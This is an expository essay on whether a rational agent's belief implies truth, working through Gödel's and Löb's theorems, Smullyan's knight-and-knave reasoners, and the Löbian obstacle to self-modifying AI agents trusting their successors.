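# Inferring truth from a rational agent's belief: what Gödel's and Löb's theorems allow

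## Inferring truth from a rational agent's belief

People often treat the fact that a rational person believes something as a reason to think it true. A patient accepts a diagnosis because a careful doctor holds it, and a chess player avoids a line because a strong opponent evidently thinks it loses. Stripped down, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent is rational.
2. The agent believes X.
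3. Therefore X is true.

Philosophers, game theorists and logicians have studied versions of this inference, and the most precise results come from logic. Theorems published by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 show that a consistent reasoner, modeled as a formal system, cannot adopt the inference as a general rule about itself or about reasoners as strong as itself. The reason for this limit and its importance outside mathematics depend first on what "rational" means.

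### Consistent, sound, or good with evidence

"Rational" can mean that an agent is *consistent* (it never believes both a statement and its negation), that it is *sound* (it believes only true statements), or that it reasons well from whatever evidence it has. Philosophers mostly have consistency and evidence in mind. Michael Titelbaum, for instance, takes rationality to concern constraints that arise from requirements of consistency among an agent's attitudes and evidence. He adds that one does not expect such requirements to make particular contents irrational to believe.

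An agent can meet both of those standards and still be wrong. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) starts from the observation that a person can be justified in believing something false. *Gettier and Justified True Belief*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives an example. Letters, telephone calls and a recent visit have convinced you that Tom lives in San Francisco, but he lives in Los Angeles. You have weighed your evidence properly, and the conclusion need not conflict with anything else you believe, so you are rational by the standards of both consistency and good reasoning. A friend who inferred that Tom lives in San Francisco because you are rational and believe it would reach a false conclusion.

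If "rational" means sound, the inference is trivially valid. An agent is sound if, for every statement X, X is true whenever the agent believes X. So if a sound agent believes a particular X, that X is true. But the argument then depends on the premise that the agent is sound, and anyone who knows that the agent believes X but doubts X has at least as much reason to doubt that premise.

The inference is useful only to someone who already has general grounds for premise 1, that the agent is sound. Checking the agent's beliefs one at a time doesn't help, because the checker would have to settle X before trusting the agent about X.

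### Being sound and knowing it

A sound agent is not in the best position to supply those grounds, as Smullyan (1987) shows in *Forever Undecided*, a book of puzzles that leads up to Gödel's theorems. Smullyan imagines an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor to the island knows logic, believes these rules and never believes anything false. A native tells the visitor: "You will never believe that I am a knight."

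An onlooker can infer that the native is a knight. If the native were a knave, the statement would be false, so the visitor would at some point believe that the native is a knight. But the visitor believes only truths, so the native would have to be a knight, which is a contradiction.

The visitor knows as much logic as the onlooker. If the visitor could run the same argument, they would come to believe that the native is a knight, which would make the native's statement false and lead to a contradiction. The visitor can't run it because the onlooker used the premise that the visitor is always right, and the puzzle doesn't stipulate that the visitor *believes* this.

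Smullyan then supposes that the visitor also believes the missing premise, that the visitor's own beliefs are always true. He calls a reasoner who believes this "conceited". The conceited visitor follows the onlooker's argument and concludes that the native is a knight, which makes the native a liar. The visitor's belief in their own accuracy has therefore led them to a false belief that a visitor without the premise would have avoided.

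Gödel discovered that ordinary arithmetic contains sentences that behave like the native, so the trick does not depend on meeting an awkward native. A visitor could avoid it by refusing to believe the island's rules, but a reasoner who accepts arithmetic cannot avoid it that way.

### Reasoners as theories

Applying Gödel's work to belief requires a precise model of a believer. The usual choice is a *theory*, meaning here a formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, such a system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A program can therefore check any proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle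 of mathematical induction.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, takes up Smullyan's phrase "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them. Believing corresponds to proving. A reasoner who believes only truths corresponds to a theory that proves only truths, and a consistent reasoner corresponds to a consistent theory. Mathematicians already rely on their own version of the inference from belief to truth, which goes from proof to truth. Kennedy, in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, writes that one of the two principles that govern a mathematician's life is that an assertion with a proof is true.

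One can also build a theory from a person's beliefs. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes the mathematical sentences that someone believes and adds everything that follows from them together with the axioms of PA. If a program could list the original beliefs, and if they do not contradict PA, the result is a consistent theory that contains PA, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to it.

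The model idealises when it moves from a person's beliefs to the enlarged collection, since nobody believes every consequence of what they believe. Smullyan grants that a reasoner would need "something like immortality" just to accept, sooner or later, all the truths of elementary logic, because there are infinitely many of them. A reader of Schwarz's essay added that a person has only finitely many arithmetical beliefs, and that the sentence expressing their consistency would, on the obvious way of writing it, be too long to be one of them. Schwarz conceded a gap in the argument about actual believers, but still found it odd that even the enlarged collection cannot contain such a sentence.

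If an agent with unlimited time and perfect logic cannot do something, more effort will not help a real person do it. But a real person may hold a belief that leads to contradiction and never draw the contradictory conclusion, so a proof about ideal agents does not automatically apply to real people. Some critics reject the model altogether. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, for example, argues that a purely syntactic system, one that only manipulates symbols by rules, is a poor model of how an agent situated in the world reasons.

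### The box

A theory of arithmetic is about numbers, but Gödel showed how it can also express claims about proofs. He assigned a number to every symbol, formula and proof. A program can check whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another, and arithmetic has a formula for this relation. From that formula one can build another which means "some number codes a proof of A". Logicians call this a *provability predicate* and write it □A, read "A is provable". In the parallel with reasoners, □A also reads "the agent believes A". *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter by Schwarz, warns that □A contains only the numeral for A's code, not the sentence A itself.

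Most confusion in this subject comes from failing to distinguish three claims. In this example, the theory is PA and A is "2 + 2 = 4".

- A is a claim about the numbers 2 and 4.
- □A is a claim about proofs: there is a PA proof of "2 + 2 = 4".
- "PA proves □A" is a claim about what PA can establish: PA contains a proof that there is such a proof.

All of these happen to be true, which makes them easy to confuse. The differences are clearer with "0 = 1" instead. PA proves only truths, so it does not prove "0 = 1". The sentence ¬□(0 = 1), meaning "0 = 1 is not provable", is therefore true, but by Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove it.

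The distinction is more familiar for belief. If A is "the bridge is safe", then A is about a bridge, □A is about an engineer's opinion, and "the engineer believes □A" is about the engineer's view of that opinion. Inferring A from □A requires the further premise "if □A, then A". The *soundness schema* is the collection of these premises, one for every sentence A. It formalizes inferring truth from belief.

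An argument that confuses these levels can reach any conclusion. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers to find the flaw in a proof that 2 = 1, whose steps all look harmless. The flaw is treating a merely assumed statement as though the theory had proved it.

### Gödel's two theorems

The *diagonal lemma* supplies the sentence that plays the part of the awkward native. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express through their codes, the lemma gives a mechanical recipe for a sentence D such that the theory proves "D is true if and only if D has that property". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against reading too much into the common description of D as a sentence about itself, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the "if and only if" have the same truth value, not the same meaning. The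 theorems need only the same truth value.

Applying the recipe to the property of being unprovable gives a sentence G for which the theory proves that G if and only if ¬□G. The native's remark had this form, since the native is a knight if and only if the visitor never believes that the native is a knight.

**Gödel's first incompleteness theorem** shows that any consistent theory containing a certain amount of arithmetic has some statement in its own language such that the theory proves neither the statement nor its negation.

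For a sound reasoner the argument is short, and *Forever Undecided* gives it as a puzzle about Paul, who never believes anything false. A native declares that Paul will never believe the native is a knight. If Paul came to believe the native is a knight, the declaration would be false, the native would be a knave, and Paul would be mistaken. So Paul never believes it, which makes the declaration true and the native a knight. Since Paul believes nothing false, he never believes the native is a knave either, and he stays undecided forever. Gödel's own proof assumed less than soundness but slightly more than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough, using a more complicated sentence.

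A statement that one theory can neither prove nor disprove is provable in another, such as the one that adds it as an axiom. So the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in every theory.

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** No consistent theory that contains a certain amount of arithmetic proves its own consistency.

Here "its own consistency" is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), where □ is the standard formula for provability. In outline, a theory such as PA can prove that if it is consistent, it does not prove G. If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which a consistent theory cannot do.

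The second theorem already limits the inference from belief to truth. One member of the soundness schema is "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to the consistency claim that 0 = 1 is not provable. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove the whole schema for itself, and Löb's theorem determines which members it can prove. Ahrenbach applies this to the logic of knowledge, whose standard axiom "if the agent knows A, then A" is known as *factivity*. Under Smullyan's parallel, factivity becomes a theory's assertion of its own soundness. Ahrenbach concludes that the usual logics of knowledge and belief need repair to describe agents who can reason about self-referential sentences.

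The theorem also yields an agent that is consistent but not sound, and much stranger than the person who is wrong about Tom. This agent believes the axioms of PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, the new axiom contradicts nothing that PA proves, so the enlarged theory is consistent even though the new axiom is false. The agent believes that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but for any particular number, it will agree that this number does not. Smullyan compares this to a cheque "payable at some bank" in a world with infinitely many banks. Every bank refuses it, but the holder can never prove that the cheque is bad, because there are always more banks to try. Checking the agent for contradictions, for however long, would not expose its false belief.

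None of this is a reason to doubt PA. In *Gödel II*, a set of lecture slides from 2025, Norrish asks whether a proof of a theory's consistency inside that same theory would reassure anyone who doubted it. It would not, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Reassurance has to come from somewhere else, as it did for PA when Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency by other means. But whatever we use to justify a theory then needs justification itself. Gödel remarked in a 1951 lecture that a person who perceives a set of axioms to be correct also perceives them to be consistent, and so has an insight that the axioms do not yield. One can add that insight as a new axiom, but the resulting stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency either.

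### What remains in dispute

Nobody in these debates contests the theorems. People disagree about whether an agent can fully trust only reasoners weaker than itself, or whether that limit comes from the way logicians formalise belief. They also disagree about whether a reasoner can know that it is sound without proving it, and whether players in a game can model opponents as rational as themselves. Finally, they dispute two proposed ways around these limits: considering only proofs below a certain length, and replacing outright belief with degrees of confidence, so that an agent defers to an expert without treating the expert as infallible.

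## Löb's theorem and why the inference fails

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove one instance of the soundness schema, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem covers the other instances. For any theory T with enough arithmetic and any sentence A, if T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", then T proves A.

Löb's theorem began as the answer to a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. H might be provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false, and neither answer is obviously right. Löb showed in 1955 that T proves H. T proves "if H is provable, then H", so H follows by his theorem.

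The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), explains why the general result is surprising. If T's axioms are sound, whatever T proves is true, so every statement of the form "if A is provable in T, then A" is true. Yet T can prove such a statement only when it can prove A.

### The three conditions

The proof relies on three facts about □, which logicians call the *derivability conditions*. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set them out in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them. With "→" for "if … then", they are:

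- D1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3. T proves □A → □□A.

Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why PA meets D1, D2 and D3. D1 holds because a proof is a finite object. If A has a proof, some particular number codes it, and PA can carry out the calculation that confirms this. D2 holds because a proof of A followed by a proof of A → B becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA. PA has to prove, as a general fact about numbers, that if there is a proof of A, there is also a proof that A is provable. The full proof takes about a dozen tedious pages.

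D1 covers only sentences that T has proved. It is easy to misread as "if A is true, then A is provable", which is false because G is true and unprovable.

The conditions are also very weak. Reading □A as "A is a sentence of arithmetic" satisfies all three, because PA can recognise sentences, yet this reading has nothing to do with proof. Löb's theorem therefore applies to any notion of belief that meets D1 to D3, not just provability, as long as the believer's theory also has the diagonal lemma.

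### The derivation

A well-known paradox has almost the same structure as Löb's proof. It uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

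Logicians call this Curry's paradox. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* uses it to introduce the proof, and points out that if the sentence concerns proof within a system instead of truth, the paradox goes away and the result is a theorem.

Suppose that T proves □A → A. Each line below is something that T proves, with "↔" for "if and only if".

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then A".
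2. ψ → (□ψ → A). This is one direction of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → A)). T has proved line 2, so by D1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → A). By D2, a proof of ψ would combine with the proof of line 2 to give a proof of "if ψ is provable, then A".
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □A). By D2 again, adding a proof that ψ is provable would give a proof of A.
6. □ψ → □□ψ. By D3, if ψ is provable, then it is provable that ψ is provable.
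7. □ψ → □A. Line 6 supplies what line 5 was missing, so if ψ is provable, A is provable.
8. □A → A. This is the hypothesis.
9. □ψ → A. Lines 7 and 8 together take us from the provability of ψ to A itself.
10. ψ. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so T also proves the left-hand side.
11. □ψ. T has just proved ψ, so D1 applies.
12. A. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every A, true or false, so T always proves that if ψ is provable, then A is provable. With the hypothesis, T also proves that if ψ is provable, then A holds, and this statement is equivalent to ψ.

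Now let A be 3 × 5 = 35. If T is consistent, it cannot prove even the mild-seeming statement "if 3 × 5 = 35 is provable, then 3 × 5 = 35". If it did, the twelve lines would end in a proof of 3 × 5 = 35, and T already proves that the answer is 15 and not 35. T does prove "if 3 × 5 = 15 is provable, then 3 × 5 = 15", but only because it proves 3 × 5 = 15, and anything implies a sentence that T has already proved. So T can prove an instance of the soundness schema only when it already proves the sentence in question, and then it doesn't need the instance to derive that sentence.

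Trusting a theory only on an easy subject doesn't help either. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* considers trusting PA only about sums, through statements of the form "if PA proves X + Y = Z, then X + Y = Z". When the sum is false, as in 1 + 2 = 5, PA cannot prove the statement unless PA is inconsistent. PA can work out every sum correctly and still be unable to prove that its proofs about sums are correct.

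Löb's theorem applies only if T proves the hypothesis, □A → A. Assuming it for the sake of argument isn't enough. Yudkowsky's puzzle proof that 2 = 1 ignores this requirement by condensing the theorem into one statement, (□A → A) → A. If A is unprovable, □A is false, so □A → A is true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The condensed statement would then imply A, so every unprovable sentence, including 2 = 1, would be true.

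Readers who discussed *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* traced the error to the late use of D1, at line 11 here. If □A → A is only an assumption, T has derived ψ from it but hasn't proved ψ outright, so D1 doesn't apply. The correct way to state the theorem as a single formula is □(□A → A) → □A, which T proves.

Löb's proof also uses ordinary logic, and Priest's essay in Inference considers giving some of it up. Priest thinks that "if A is provable, then A" seems true by the meaning of "prove", so a good axiom system for arithmetic ought to prove every instance. Some systems do this by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but they also prove both G and its negation. Löb's argument fails in these systems because modus ponens, the step from P and "if P then Q" to Q, is not valid. This approach keeps the whole soundness schema, but it doesn't help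 someone who wanted to trust an agent *because* the agent is consistent.

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is the contradiction 0 = 1. The hypothesis is then that T proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, the instance of the soundness schema that amounts to T's consistency. So if T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

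The sentence ψ also becomes Gödel's sentence G, because it is now equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then 0 = 1", or simply "ψ is not provable".

### Smullyan's reasoners

Smullyan (1986), in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*, recast these theorems as facts about people who think about their own beliefs, and *Forever Undecided* develops the idea at length. Smullyan grades reasoners by how much they know about themselves:

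- Type 1 reasoners believe every truth of elementary logic, and if they believe p and "if p then q", they sooner or later believe q.
- Type 2 reasoners also believe that they reason this way.
- Type 3 reasoners, in addition, believe that they believe p whenever they believe p.
- Type 4 reasoners also believe that they have this habit: "if I ever believe p, I will believe that I believe p".

Type 2 adds D2 to type 1, type 3 adds D1, and type 4 adds D3. No type 5 is needed, because a type 4 reasoner already believes everything in the description of type 4.

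The book presents Löb's theorem through a story about rheumatism. A type 4 reasoner considers visiting the island of knights and knaves for its mineral baths and asks a doctor whether the cure works. The doctor says that the cure is largely psychological and will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor and takes the cure, but then worries because they have no evidence that they will ever believe in it. A native says that if the reasoner ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work.

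The reasoner thinks, "Suppose I come to believe that this native is a knight. Then I will believe his remark. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will conclude that the cure will work. The doctor says that if I believe the cure will work, it will. So if I ever believe the native is a knight, the cure will work. That is what the native told me, so he is a knight. Now I believe he is a knight, so the cure will work."

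The native's remark corresponds to ψ, and the doctor's assurance corresponds to □A → A. When the resulting belief is about a cure, it is pleasant to hold, and it is true if the doctor was right. But the same reasoning works for any belief. Someone who accepts "if I ever believe that 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35" and meets a native who makes the matching remark will end up believing that 3 × 5 = 35. Anyone who considers themselves infallible at multiplication accepts that assurance, along with a similar one for every other wrong product.

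Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if they believe "if I believe p, then p" only when they already believe p. Löb's theorem then says that a type 4 reasoner is modest if, for every p, some native makes a suitable self-referential remark. In arithmetic, the diagonal lemma supplies a corresponding sentence for every p. A conceited reasoner accepts "if I believe p, then p" for every p, so one who is also modest believes everything, including contradictions.

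More self-knowledge makes self-trust more dangerous. The conceited visitor who was told "You will never believe that I am a knight" needed only type 1 logic to arrive at a false belief. A type 4 visitor in the same position becomes inconsistent merely by believing that they are consistent, which is a much weaker assumption than the conceited visitor's.

Smullyan calls a reasoner *stable* if, whenever they believe that they believe p, they really do believe p. Most people would assume this of themselves. A modest reasoner who does so is either inconsistent or wrong about being stable. They believe "if I believe that I believe 0 = 1, then I believe 0 = 1". This has the form "if I believe p, then p", where p is "I believe 0 = 1", so by modesty they believe p. They now believe that they believe 0 = 1, so if they are stable, they do believe 0 = 1 and are inconsistent.

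A consistent, modest type 4 reasoner cannot believe of any proposition that they don't believe it. An inconsistent reasoner believes everything, so believing this of even one proposition would lead them to conclude that they are consistent, which they cannot do. *Forever Undecided* shows that if such a reasoner is also stable, they can't believe that they are inconsistent either, so they can never decide whether they are consistent.

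### Two agents with the same theory

The inference from belief to truth usually concerns someone else's belief. Suppose Ada and Ben both reason with T, and Ada learns that Ben has proved X. She hasn't seen the proof, and perhaps has only a reliable record that Ben's search for one succeeded.

Ada has learned □X. To infer X, she needs □X → X, which is the soundness schema again, because Ben's theory is the same as hers. By Löb's theorem, T proves □X → X only if T proves X. Ben's proof exists, so T does prove □X → X here, but that doesn't help Ada. The twelve lines turn any proof of □X → X into a proof of X, so if she could find a proof of □X → X, she could write down a proof of X without relying on Ben.

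An agent can believe □X without contradiction even when X is false. Suppose that Ada and Ben both reason in T, that T is consistent, and that Ada comes to accept, on bad evidence, that Ben has proved 3 × 5 = 35. To refute the report, T would have to prove that it does not prove 3 × 5 = 35, and no consistent theory can prove that about itself. Ada can therefore go on believing both that 3 × 5 = 15 and that Ben has a proof in T of 3 × 5 = 35, without ever deriving a contradiction.

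Instead of a principle, Ada might settle for the habit of writing down X whenever she can prove that Ben has proved X. If T is sound, it proves □X only when X is provable, as an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* illustrates, so the habit never leads her to a sentence that T doesn't already prove. This is Smullyan's stability in another form. T can have this property without being able to prove that it does, so Ada can copy Ben's theorems without error but can't justify the practice from within T.

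Yudkowsky drew attention to this two-agent reading in August 2008. A parenthetical remark in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* suggests that being unable to trust a proof system just like one's own may be a problem for AI systems that modify themselves. *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* argues by analogy with the theorem that people should trust a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, not because they think it.

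The analogy rests on the difference between two ways of extending PA. The first adds the soundness schema for PA, which consists of every statement of the form "if PA proves A, then A". The resulting theory is stronger than PA, and it is sound if PA is. The second tries to build a theory that contains the soundness schema for *itself*. By Löb's theorem, that theory proves everything. As a reader discussing the second essay noted, the problem is trusting yourself because you trust yourself, and someone outside PA can still believe that PA proves only truths.

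The theorem does not establish the slogan as advice to human beings, because it is not about where thoughts come from. The slogan fits Ada's situation reasonably well, though. She cannot prove "Ben uses my rules, and I am reliable," but she can check that each step of Ben's proof follows a rule she accepts.

### Why two agents cannot vouch for each other

If Ada can't certify a copy of herself, perhaps two agents with different theories could certify each other. Let Ada reason with a theory S and Ben with a different theory T, both with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems. Suppose Ada trusts Ben's theory in the sense that S proves "if T proves X, then X" for every X, and Ben trusts Ada's theory in the weaker sense that T proves S is consistent.

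1. T proves that S is consistent.
2. So S proves that T proves this. Ben's proof is a finite text, and S has enough arithmetic to check it.
3. S also proves "if T proves that S is consistent, then S is consistent". This is one instance of S's trust in T.
4. So S proves that S is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.

Ada did nothing reckless. She verified a correct proof, from a source she trusted, of a favorable conclusion about herself. But the argument shows that if T certifies that S is consistent, S can trust T only if S is inconsistent, in which case T's certification is false.

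Full trust isn't necessary. Suppose S proves only that T is consistent, and T proves that S is consistent. Then S can prove its own consistency as follows. If S were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1. T has enough arithmetic to check that proof, so T would prove that S is inconsistent. But S can verify that T also proves S consistent, so T would be inconsistent. Since S proves that T is consistent, it can conclude that S is consistent. S has again proved its own consistency, so S is inconsistent. The same argument works with S and T exchanged, so two consistent theories can never prove each other consistent.

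Adding a third party doesn't solve the problem. If S trusts T, T trusts U, and U proves that S is consistent, then T can check U's proof and adopt its conclusion. S then again trusts a system that proves S's consistency.

*Forever Undecided* compares relying on a theory's proof of its own consistency to believing that someone is truthful because they say so. Mutual certification has the same problem, even though the testimony comes from somebody else. Ada accepts Ben's word only because she trusts him, so a circle of such endorsements ends with her vouching for herself.

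### What Ada can still do

None of this is evidence against Ben. If T is sound, then whatever Ben proves in T is true, and so is every instance of the soundness schema for T. Ada would be unable to prove that Ben is reliable even if he had never made a mistake and never would. She can't prove her own reliability either, so she can't treat this limit as a reason to prefer her own conclusions to his.

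When Ada and Ben share a theory, she can also ask to see the proof. Checking it is mechanical and doesn't require assuming that Ben is rational. If every step is valid, she has a proof of X and doesn't need to infer X from □X. However, she needs the whole proof and enough time to read it. Löb's theorem does not account for these limits, since □X means that a proof of some length exists. Versions of the theorem that limit proof length need separate treatment.

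Checking proofs one at a time gives her no guarantee about proofs that Ben hasn't written yet. She needs a stronger theory than his for that. ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, proves that everything PA proves is true, so an agent who reasons with ZFC can accept in advance whatever an agent who reasons with PA will prove.

Only a stronger theory can certify a weaker one in this way. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that no weaker theory can prove ZFC consistent either, because ZFC can prove whatever the weaker theory proves. A theory stronger than ZFC can prove that ZFC is consistent, but this would hardly reassure anyone who doubts ZFC, since they would have to accept even more to believe the proof. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) applies the same limit to AI systems that build their own successors.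 If a system can prove only weaker systems sound, it seems unable to build a successor that trusts as much mathematics as it does.

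## The view that agents can fully trust only weaker reasoners

Ada could ask Ben for his proof and check it, but an agent handing future work to another reasoner can't do that, because the other reasoner hasn't written those proofs yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 report by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies this problem. A "tiling" agent builds a successor like itself, which builds another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. The *Löbian obstacle* is the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for such an agent. Taken at full strength, the argument implies that an agent that acts only on proofs can fully trust another reasoner only if that reasoner's theory is weaker than its own.

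### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose an agent has a goal and reasons with a theory T. Call an action safe if it leads to the goal or at worst changes nothing. The agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. One thing it can do is build a successor that follows the same rule, and it has to prove that this is safe too. The obvious argument has three steps:

1. The successor will do b only if it has proved in T that b is safe.
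2. So if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.
3. So if the successor does b, then b is safe.

The agent can establish steps 1 and 2 by reading the successor's design. Step 3 needs the soundness schema for T, which says that if T proves an action b is safe, then b is safe, for every b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of this schema only if T already proves that the action is safe.

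In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein, who worked on the problem at MIRI workshops, describes the natural reaction that the agent should trust proofs in T because its designers do, since they would otherwise have given it a different theory. But the designers' confidence in T comes from outside T, and the agent has only T to reason with.

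The agent could avoid step 3 by working out in advance every action its successor will take and proving each one safe. But it would then have done all the successor's thinking itself, and would have little reason to build one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this approach by requiring that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent must therefore rely on general facts about how the successor chooses.

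If the successor uses a weaker theory that T proves sound, step 3 works for every b at once. The agent can then approve the successor without knowing what it will decide.

### What a descending chain loses

Under this restriction, each successor is weaker than the agent that built it. Let T₀ be PA, T₁ be PA plus the soundness schema for PA, T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with T₃ can build a successor with T₂, which can build one with T₁, which can build one with T₀. The agent with T₀ cannot approve another agent that has all of PA.

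Each handover loses some theorems. T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, but T₂ does not. The hydra game gives an example that is not about the theories themselves. A player cuts heads off a branching creature, which grows new copies of nearby branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads they cut. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, and even proves that it has such a proof for every height, but it does not prove the single statement that the player beats hydras of *all* heights.

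T₁ proves that statement easily. PA already proves that, for every height, PA can prove that hydras of that height die, and T₁ adds that whatever PA proves is true. (The soundness schema has to cover statements about an arbitrary number, as it usually does.) An agent that uses T₁ can therefore carry out a plan that works only because every hydra dies, but the successor it is allowed to build, which uses PA, would have to refuse the same plan.

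Starting higher up the chain only delays the end. An agent with T₁₀₀₀ gets a thousand handovers before it reaches PA. The union of all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on proves each of them sound, but an agent with the union still has to pick a particular Tₙ for its successor, which leaves only finitely many handovers. Logicians can extend the chain beyond the union by numbering its theories with ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

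A designer can easily make agents trust their predecessors by giving each new agent an axiom that its predecessor's theory was sound. The agents then grow stronger with every generation. This doesn't help the predecessor, which has to decide whether to build the successor but can't prove that the successor's stronger theory is sound.

### Four things an equal cannot do

The obstacle also affects agents that never build a successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a machine M reasons with a theory S and may perform some action once it has established a sentence A.

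The problem of *naturalistic trust* adds an action to Ada's problem. M builds an assistant that proves theorems in S, and when the assistant reports a proof of A, M has to check every line before it may act. Weaver finds this puzzling because M already knows how the check will turn out.

*Reflective trust* is M's trust in itself, and Weaver concludes that "evidently M cannot even trust itself." M might have a short proof that a proof of A exists, and even a program that would write that proof out. But M cannot act until it has run the program, even if the proof is astronomically long.

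Both of these cases have a simple remedy: change the rule for acting without changing the theory. M's designers believe that S is sound, so they can let M act on □A in any way it could act on A. M still can't prove "if □A, then A", but it no longer needs that proof to act.

The remedy doesn't cover *reflectively coherent trust*. Here the condition for acting is a general statement, "A(n) holds for every n". M has proved that for every n it can prove A(n), much as PA can for hydras of every height. It still can't infer the general statement. One might hope to design S so that whenever S proves "for every n, A(n) is provable", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the usual kind has this property, and the proof is short:

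1. Let A(g) say "g is not the code of a proof in S of 0 = 1".
2. Take any number g. If g does not code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so S proves A(g).
3. If g does code such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).
4. Either way S proves A(g). S can carry out this reasoning itself, so S proves "for every g, A(g) is provable".
5. If S had the desired property, it would therefore prove "for every g, A(g)". That says S is consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem a consistent S cannot prove.

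The new rule for acting fails in this case because M has proved only that each instance is provable, not that the general statement is. Unlike a long proof, which only takes time to write out, a proof of the general statement may not exist.

In *disjunctive trust*, M proves "A or □A". M should act if A is true, and A is true if it is provable, so M should act either way. But M can't act under either the original rule or the relaxed one, because it hasn't proved either half.

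M would reach false conclusions if it ignored provability altogether and treated any sentence as though its boxes weren't there. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", a form of Gödel's second theorem. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver proposes adding a predicate for rational assertibility, while Ahrenbach proposes changing the logic of belief. Both think the fault lies in how logicians have formalised belief.

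Delegation is harder than any of the four cases. When M lets another agent act, it has to accept in advance every judgment that agent will ever make, rather than one judgment already made, as it does when it uses an assistant's theorem. Weaver suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only proves theorems and reports them, which turns delegation back into naturalistic trust. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some parts of its code. The drawback is that the original agent, or its original code, has to stay in charge of every action.

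### The thesis advisors

Fallenstein invented a parable to show why the ban on fully trusting an equally strong reasoner may be reasonable, even though it has so far looked like a defect in formal systems.

Suppose a young mathematician tells you a theorem, and you ask for the proof. She says she heard it from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and states only what the advisor has proved, so she is bound to accept it. You ask how the advisor proved it, and she says the advisor heard it from the advisor's own advisor, after making the same checks. Suppose also that human history has no beginning, so the chain of advisors goes back forever. Everyone in it accepted the theorem because the previous advisor had, and nobody ever proved it any other way. The mathematician doesn't see why this worries you. She thinks infinitely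 many people have proved the theorem, each in a slightly different way, because each proof cites a different advisor.

If reasoners may accept whatever an equal has proved, each student in an endless chain could cite an advisor's proof of a theorem, even 0 = 1, without anyone breaking a rule. Löb's theorem prevents this by forcing each advisor to use a weaker theory than her student. Fallenstein expected, but had no formal proof, that such a sequence must end after finitely many steps if the theories are sound. The last advisor must then have proved the theorem without citing an advisor of her own.

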